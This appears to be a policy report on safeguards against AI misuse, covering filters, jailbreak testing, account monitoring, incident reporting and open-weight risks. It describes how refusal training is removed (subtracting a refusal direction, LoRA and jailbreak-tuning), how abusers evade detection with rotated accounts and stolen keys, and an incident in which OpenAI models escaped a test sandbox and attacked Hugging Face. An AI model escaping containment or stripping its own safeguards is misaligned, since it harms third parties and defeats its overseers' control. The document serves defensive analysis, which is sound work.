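Biologists and security researchers often need the help that a filter blocks. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Defenders and attackers use the same methods to find faults in software. Stokel-Walker (2026) raised this dilemma about the government's shutdown of Fable in June in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

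Average refusal rates don't show this problem because the errors are concentrated in a few fields. In the worked example, the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of innocent exchanges. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges came from professional biologists and all the wrong blocks were among them, the filter would block half of the biologists' exchanges. Published tests show the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

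Anthropic acknowledges the frustration but argues that an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal, that perfecting the filter first would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months, and that a mistake in biology could be catastrophic. The company promised to narrow the filter and to give professionals another route.

This defence is fairly strong for the general public, since Anthropic removed most of the unnecessary biology blocks within about two months. It is weaker for professional researchers. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and the alternative route had barely opened by September. Anthropic reports how often the filter fires but not how much research it delays, so its figures cannot show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

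A better case for broad blocking depends on marginal risk. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities available nowhere else, which would justify a broad filter at launch. That justification weakens as other models gain the same abilities, and Anthropic would then have reason to relax the filter even if it had not become more accurate.

### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

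Before release, the developer has to turn test results like these into an estimate of residual risk. The institute advises developers to consider how many people will have access and at what level, and to repeat the red-team tests after adding safeguards. It also recommends comparing the testers' skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and making the task easier if the testers have less. Sharma and colleagues did some of this by explaining the system's design to their testers and telling them which answers had passed.

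A test that finds nothing still leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate *r* per hour of effort, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably consistent with an empty result is

*r* ≈ 3/*T*.

For the 1,736 hours spent on the probe design, that is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work by one person. For the 1,000 hours outsiders spent on Fable's cyber safeguards, it is one per 330 hours. A more skilled attacker might need less time.

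Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial protection helps. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps to make, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the same rate as the study's most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers called their model illustrative, and a real attacker could retry failed steps or look up the answers elsewhere.

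Protections outside the model can lower the remaining risk. Companies that make DNA can screen customers' orders. The institute suggested that an AI system could attach a signed certificate to a genetic design, recording where the design came from and what the user intended.

Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims instead to make them so slow and difficult that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. By that standard, a filter that takes 30 hours to defeat is good enough only if the company notices the attack within that time.

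## Monitoring use and responding to abuse

A developer that expects some attackers to get past its filters needs a way to detect them. Monitoring tracks what an account or group of accounts does over days or weeks, so it can catch people whose individual requests look innocent to a filter that checks one exchange at a time. But it covers only use that passes through the developer's own servers, and an attacker with AI agents can often finish the attack before anyone investigates.

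### NIST's sixth objective

The U.S. AI Safety Institute devoted the sixth objective of NIST AI 800-1 to this work and divided it into five practices:

1. Monitor for misuse. The developer builds or buys automated detection, tests it periodically with red teams, and asks hosting platforms and other distributors to share what they find.
2. Respond to incidents. The developer decides in advance who is responsible, plans for plausible new kinds of misuse and, if the risk justifies it, holds drills.
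3. Set up channels for reports. Employees, contractors and the public need a way to raise concerns and get a timely decision, and the developer should protect and reward people who report problems.
4. Protect outside researchers. The developer publishes rules for disclosing flaws and promises not to sue or suspend researchers who follow them in good faith.
5. Pay bounties for flaws, as software companies do for security bugs.

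To detect abuse, the institute suggested running cheap automated scans on all traffic and having people check what the scans flag. This saves money and protects privacy, because staff read fewer conversations. The protection for researchers matters because testing a safeguard looks the same as attacking it, and without that protection a researcher who finds a jailbreak may lose their account.

The objective sets no time limit for noticing misuse, so a developer could follow all five practices with a system that takes months to find an abuser.

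### From a signal to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use what they learn to improve the company's defences. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

A single classifier flag is weak evidence of abuse, but several flags on one account can be strong evidence. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent messages. If its errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 innocent messages a month has a 39% chance of at least one flag but only about a one in 6,000 chance of five or more. An abuser who sends ten harmful requests, each with a 93% chance of detection, will almost certainly get at least five flags.

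In practice the errors are not independent. A biologist who asks about viruses all day may trigger five false alarms in a morning, so a person should look at the account before the company suspends it.

Abusers can stay below such a threshold by spreading their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news. If each account drew two flags a month, the total would be 58 without any account reaching five.

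Investigators therefore group accounts by shared traits such as payment details, internet addresses or habits. The Bangladeshi operator's software always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. A detector can look for such a pattern in any account.

Abusers also reveal their identities in what they write to a model. Iranian propaganda workers hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

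For a minor violation, a company can warn the user or restrict the account. Most of the published cases are serious enough for a ban, but bans are easy to evade. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts too, and has built detectors for the operator's behaviour.

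The company may also need to notify victims. After banning members of a criminal group that stole customer data from businesses, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and the victims. Notifying victims is particularly important when an attacker has stolen a customer's API key, because the customer may not know that it has to cancel the key.

### Finding patterns without reading every chat

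Staff cannot read millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system that shows analysts what people use Claude for without showing them the conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
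3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster.
4. Software removes clusters with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the rest for private details.
5. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

An analyst might notice several hundred accounts asking for nearly identical product reviews. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation seemed to break Anthropic's rules. The company also used Clio to find errors in its classifiers, which had flagged people asking for help with job applications and with fights in fantasy games.

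The minimum cluster size protects individuals' privacy, but it also hides a lone attacker with an unusual request, so Clio is better at finding campaigns than one person planning violence. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. Users' privacy then depends on the company's internal rules rather than on the system's design.

### Three operations that used Claude

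Anthropic learned of one operation through a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic was using Claude to write daily pro-Russian, anti-French material for a local radio station and to make it sound like the work of local journalists. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detectors for similar behaviour.

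Claude had refused one request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The user then switched to anonymous sources. The material aired on FM radio and spread through Telegram channels and news outlets, so the ban came after the operation had reached an audience.

In another case, an advertising agency in France used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Shared web hosting tied the sites to a single operator.

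Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had attracted little genuine attention. But the ban probably came at least eleven weeks after the simultaneous articles, since the company's report covers only operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

The third case was an attack by a single French-speaking activist on European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist did not need a Claude account, because a custom program searched public software packages for exposed API keys. It rotated among the keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

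That campaign used stolen keys for a month. In the business data thefts, members of the criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their intrusions were much faster, and one went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Monitoring that takes weeks can still stop an influence campaign before it finds an audience, but it is too slow to save the first victims of an intrusion and can only limit the number of later victims.

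### What threat reports can show

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This selection also affects comparisons between countries. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), probably originated in China, but this does not mean that 40% of all abuse does.

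Developers rarely publish totals for the accounts they ban over misuse. One exception is an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. About two-thirds had been used to write malware or other offensive tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). If next year's total is higher, readers will not be able to tell whether abuse has grown or detection has improved.

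No report can list the abuse that its publisher missed, but companies could estimate how much there is. Let *n*₁ be the number of operations a company finds by itself, *n*₂ the number that outsiders find, and *m* the number that both find. If the two searches are independent, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose a company finds 80 operations and outsiders find 20, including 12 the company already knew about. This overlap suggests that the company catches about 60% of operations, which implies a total of about 133. Neither group would have found about 45 of those. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find large, careless operations.

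Readers cannot make this calculation from the published cases. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic found at least five through its own detection or investigations and at least one through a tip. Readers do not know how many tips concerned operations Anthropic was already investigating.

The reports are good evidence that a kind of abuse exists and of how it works, but poor evidence of how common it is. The companies that publish them benefit from looking vigilant, although Anthropic also published an unflattering account of thieves using stolen keys for weeks.

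Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its most capable models, which was distillation. All the other operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Stronger safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable was on general sale for only about two months of the period, too short to support a firm conclusion.

### Abuse that developers cannot see

Each developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that abusers combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps. The Russian operation that returned in 2025 used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Anthropic can see people preparing a campaign on Claude, but it cannot follow the campaign once the material leaves its service.

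Resold access makes it even harder to tell who is using a model. According to Anthropic, thieves sell stolen keys and login sessions to brokers, who often supply unauthorised resellers. The developer's logs show a legitimate customer, but the access may have been resold several times before reaching the actual user. Some sellers also cheat their buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, but secretly sent requests to a different model and stole its customers' Anthropic login details.

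The UK's National Cyber Security Centre hears from victims whatever model the attacker used, so its reports are a useful comparison with those of developers. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, and named cheap open models and illicitly resold access as sources of the AI. Developers cannot monitor an open model that runs on someone else's computer, and resold access looks like normal business. A developer could therefore report fewer cases while the total number of attacks rises.

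The centre and Anthropic agree that the attacks are familiar. They rely on stolen passwords, unpatched systems and deceptive emails, but AI makes them faster and cheaper. Potential victims therefore have to provide much of the defence, since they can fix these weaknesses whether or not a developer notices the attacker.

### Sharing between competitors

A ban by one developer does little if the abuser moves to another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information on threats. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

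According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement lets members share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve detection or test their own safeguards. These limits help competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law or giving away trade secrets.

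According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. The forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. It says the exchange has improved members' safety, but gives no figures or examples of attacks the exchange stopped. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how members use the agreement unclear, and the forum's later accounts have added little that outsiders could check.

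The agreement probably does not cover most scams and fake news networks, because it focuses on weapons, advanced cyberattacks and threats to the models themselves. Yet OpenAI has seen scams and fake news networks move between companies' models. Anthropic shares details of influence operations with other companies and researchers, but decides case by case. The forum's agreement also leaves out xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers, though the forum plans to try sharing with non-members.

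### Duties to report serious incidents

California and the European Union now require developers to report the worst incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act applies this requirement to providers of models with systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
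| California, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another public safety agency |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
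| EU code | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days | Same |

California's reporting duty applies to every developer of a frontier model, including those too small to face all of the law's requirements. But the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so smaller ones risk less by not reporting.

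California's triggers are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. For cyberattacks, the statute also requires the model to have acted without meaningful human oversight. The three operations described above probably would not have qualified. In the EU, the theft of 140,000 people's political data might count as a violation of fundamental rights law, although a company could dispute whether its model caused the violation.

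In a July 2026 incident that did not involve misuse, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. California's law did not require OpenAI to report this because nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, which shows that a developer monitoring its own experiments can be slower to identify an attack than the victim.

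The Frontier Model Forum argues for precise, limited triggers for reporting because too many reports would make the serious ones harder to notice. It wants companies to share near misses voluntarily, and warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. The concern about deadlines is reasonable, but the EU code largely addresses it by accepting an initial report and requiring updates and a final report later. The argument for voluntary sharing of near misses is weaker, because it comes from the companies that would have to report and the forum's current agreement sends the information to competitors rather than to the government.

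### Whether anyone has filed a report

The public cannot yet tell whether any developer has filed a report under California's law. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which does not show how many have been received. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The state must publish an anonymised summary every year, but State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

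Confidentiality has advantages, since a report may describe a jailbreak that still works, and a company may be more candid if its competitors cannot read it. But a summary that gives only a total might not show whether companies report promptly or which of them report at all. Employees may also provide information. SB 53 protects workers who assess the risk of critical incidents if they raise an alarm, the news site CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect.

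On 18 November, California released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Eight days earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) had called on the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California's choices will matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Requiring companies to report large data thefts and near misses would give officials information that they now get only if a company volunteers it.

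## Models whose weights can be downloaded or stolen

Developers can report only the misuse they learn about, and they may never learn about misuse of open-weight models, because people download such models and run them on their own computers. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model is also beyond the developer's control.

### What stops working

Suppose the maker of the photo app stops using the developer's API, downloads an open image model and runs it on its own machines.

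| Practice | On the developer's servers | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and identity checks | The developer decides who may send requests | Nobody needs an account |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | Every request passes through them | The user can leave them out |
| Logs | The developer keeps them | Only the person running the model can keep any |
| Watermarks added during or after generation | The user cannot reach the software | The user can delete that step |
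| Repairs and withdrawal | The developer can fix or remove the model | Old copies stay in use |

A cloud company that rents out an open model can still run classifiers and keep logs. But nobody can make everyone who runs the model do the same, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A malicious user can choose a host that checks nothing, or run the model privately.

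Google and Anthropic add their text watermarks in the software that picks each word. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods do not suit open models, because the user controls that software. Any protection meant to survive a download has to be in the weights.

### Refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training changes the model's weights, but attackers can reverse its effect, sometimes by fine-tuning on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A technique called LoRA lets them do this with little computing power by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged.

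Another attack needs no fine-tuning. The attacker compares the model's internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction *r* that distinguishes refusals, and subtracts it as the model runs:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *r*)*r*.

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers at one point in the network, and *r* has length 1. The result has no component in the refusal direction.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters. For each model and attack, they tested 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to every request but could no longer help much.

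The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples written in the style of jailbreaks.

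Defences tend to perform much better in the papers that introduce them than in independent tests. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defence lasts only several hundred when other teams attack it.

Some attackers would not need to tamper with a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

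### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach the model, which takes more work than uncovering something it has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

For the main phase of training, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist drawn from biology papers with possible weapons uses. This removed 8.4% of the documents. In one version, they added a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless biology documents that the blocklist would have discarded. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

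To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse on this material than an unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects.

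The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models unchanged.

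This is the best result so far for any safeguard in open weights, but the attack was modest. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. A state weapons programme could spend thousands of times more. The models were also small, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to guide someone through laboratory work.

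Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper needs the model less. They also trained models on false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

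### Filtering out hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried a similar approach with hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, but kept general programming data, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filter doubled the failure rate, but the model still outperformed its predecessor.

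Outside tests suggest that this leaves a great deal of skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

Filtering achieved less here than in biology, likely for two reasons. First, hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer cannot remove one without damaging the other. Second, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the filter probably came too late to remove what K3 had already learned.

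### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can also train a model to favour the same words that watermarking software would. The model then watermarks its text whatever software the user runs. *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* (2025) reports that models trained this way showed no general loss on standard benchmarks and some gains in mathematics, though the extra training may explain the gains.

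The main difficulty is making watermarks last. Users of open models routinely fine-tune them, merge them with other models, or store their weights less precisely to save memory. Gloaguen and colleagues found that existing watermarks did not survive such changes. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes tests of newer methods, including one in which an attacker fine-tunes the model on up to 60 million tokens of web text. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a watermark. After a model is trained to follow instructions, its watermark may still be strong in general text but weak in its answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot.

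The EU code sets a lighter rule for open-source providers on the removal of metadata marks. This is sensible, because such a provider has no account to suspend when someone removes them. The AI Act still requires open systems to mark their output. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably also has to meet the Act's documentation duties in full, because it is likely to count as a systemic risk.

### Before an open release

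NIST AI 800-1 does not tell developers whether to publish their weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised red teams to find the lowest level of access an attack needs, from a limited API up to the weights themselves. For an open release, sending prompts is therefore not enough, and testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

The institute also suggested releasing models in stages, because a developer has few ways to limit a model once copies are widespread. A developer can first offer the model through an API to see what people do with it, or give it to a small group, such as security professionals who can fix the flaws it finds. It can then widen access. Plans for responding to misuse should cover the case where the developer can't reduce access, so that it can at least apply what it learns from an incident to the next release.

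Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in its apps and API on 24 October and released the weights on 4 November. Eleven days may be enough to discover a crude fault, but it is too short to learn much about misuse, given that Anthropic and its customers took weeks to notice some of the campaigns that used Claude.

A developer's estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline it chooses. Moonshot said that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is too lenient because the frontier includes closed models that most attackers cannot use freely. An anonymous criminal has no access to Mythos 5, so an open model of equal skill may give that person new capabilities even though it does not extend the frontier. A fairer baseline would be the best open model already available, plus whatever an attacker can get from closed models despite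 their safeguards.

### Protecting weights from theft

A thief may gain more from a closed model than from an open one, because developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the weights. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights. Someone who stole them would not get either model's classifiers, and could use all the abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public.

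The third objective of NIST AI 800-1 addresses the risk of theft. The developer should first consider who might want to steal the model, including its own employees, and how skilled they are. It can also hire testers to attempt a break-in. It should then limit which staff can access the weights, or require two people to act together to do so. It should also guard against "extraction attacks", in which an outsider learns enough about the model to recreate it without copying the file.

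Another recommended measure is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes. A thief could copy it in under seven hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same copy takes about 28 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

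The institute's firmest advice is not to develop a model that depends on secrecy until the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated", and to adjust or halt the work if that risk rises, but it leaves developers to judge what is sufficient.

### What hosting platforms can do

The institute suggested that developers of open models ask hosting platforms to watch for misuse, keep a channel for reports, and work with the platforms against versions altered to make misuse easier.

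A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can see a model's files, description and number of downloads, but not how people use the model after downloading it. It can take down a version advertised as never refusing requests, but researchers use such versions too, and removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face also lets developers require people to share contact details and accept terms before downloading a model. This deters casual misuse and gives investigators a list of names, but anyone who downloads the files can repost them elsewhere.

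### A lead of three to seven months

Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions on a closed model delay misuse more than they prevent it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points on a general index, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

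The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

| What the test measured | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May |
| Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI, July |
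| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI, July |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December |
| Attacks on new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months when the weights came out | AISI, December |

These figures depend on the tests used. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may overstate how well open models perform. The real gap could be longer than Raschka's three months.

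The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Within months, attackers may have models without safeguards that can do whatever the strongest closed models can do today. Some organisations take longer than that to update their software, and an open model can exploit even a short delay. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

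Uren argued in June 2026 that open models were making restrictions on Anthropic's model pointless (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). This overstates the case, because a few months' delay is valuable if defenders use the restricted model first to find and repair flaws.

A model with three trillion parameters needs far more memory than a home computer has, which delays some attackers a little longer. But models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, according to an August 2025 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

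### Whether to release

Open models have benefits that a closed service cannot fully match. A hospital can run one without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and count on it staying available and unchanged by others. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including the tampering experiments by Hossain and colleagues. Moonshot argues that open models also help defence, because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

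The difference in cost between models supports this argument. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. At the lower price, a small charity could afford to test its network many times, but a criminal could also afford many attempts to break into it.

The strongest objection to open release is that it is irreversible. After the jailbreak in June, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a classifier, but Moonshot could not do the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The institute advises a larger margin of safety where a risk is more severe or less certain, and the same reasoning applies where the developer cannot correct a mistake.

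The question became more pressing in the autumn of 2026 with "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought this was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures do not show that open models increased the harm, because defenders find and publish flaws too.

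Most open models probably add little risk, since similar ones are already available. The case for restraint is strongest when a model is clearly more capable than every earlier open one in a dangerous field. In biology, a developer can filter the training data with little downside, so it has little excuse for publishing a powerful model without filtering. Filtering has worked less well against hacking, where more depends on defenders fixing their software before the next open model arrives.

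## Evaluation before and after release

Developers evaluate a model before release to find out what a malicious user could do with it. They have to repeat the tests after release because they keep changing the model and its safeguards, customers connect it to new tools, and attackers learn to use it better. Governments have published fairly detailed advice on what to test, but mostly let developers decide how often to test.

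### One round of tests

Suppose a developer fears that a criminal gang will use its next model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. A full round of evaluation has six stages:

1. Threat model. Before training, the developer writes a threat profile of the gang. It lists the steps from finding a vulnerable server to locking the hospital's files, and notes where the model could help.
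2. Automated tests. Software sets the model many small tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a program, and scores the results.
3. Expert red-teaming. Security specialists try to carry out a realistic attack with the model's help, despite its safeguards.
4. Trials with people. The developer compares what people achieve with the model and without it.
5. Decision. The developer releases the model as planned, adds safeguards, restricts access or waits.
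6. Repetition, on a schedule or when something changes.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested, under the fourth objective of NIST AI 800-1, using cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to slower, more precise tests if the result is unclear or worrying. This order saves money. A false alarm in the cheap tests leads only to more testing, but if they miss a dangerous ability, the developer stops testing for it.

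Weak elicitation, or failing to get the model's best performance, is one cause of false reassurance. A model that can't break into a test network from a one-line prompt may succeed with a hacking toolkit and ten attempts. The institute advised evaluators to adjust the prompts, the surrounding software and even the model's training, and to allow for any effort that attackers could make but evaluators could not. The safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code sets a clearer minimum, which requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the threat model.

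Red teams often work on a harmless substitute for the harmful task. The institute recommended a substitute at least as easy as the real task, so that a team's failure suggests it would fail at the real task too. It also recommended that teams be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. It said they should consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. Testing without safeguards shows what someone would gain by stealing or jailbreaking the model, and comparing the first two tests shows how much the safeguards help.

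The decision to proceed depends on limits that the developer sets in advance. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to define measurable "risk tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. A developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add protections and assess the risk again. As under the American guidelines, each company chooses its own limits, but a signatory of the code has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

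### Trials with people

Automated tests measure a model's capabilities, but not how much they would help a person carry out the harm described in the threat model. To measure this, a developer can randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless version of a dangerous task. One group can use the model and ordinary tools, while the control group can use only the ordinary tools. The difference between their success rates is called the uplift.

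Uplift trials need enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. If 12 of 40 volunteers succeed without the model and 20 of another 40 succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the model made no difference. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, that probability falls below 1%.

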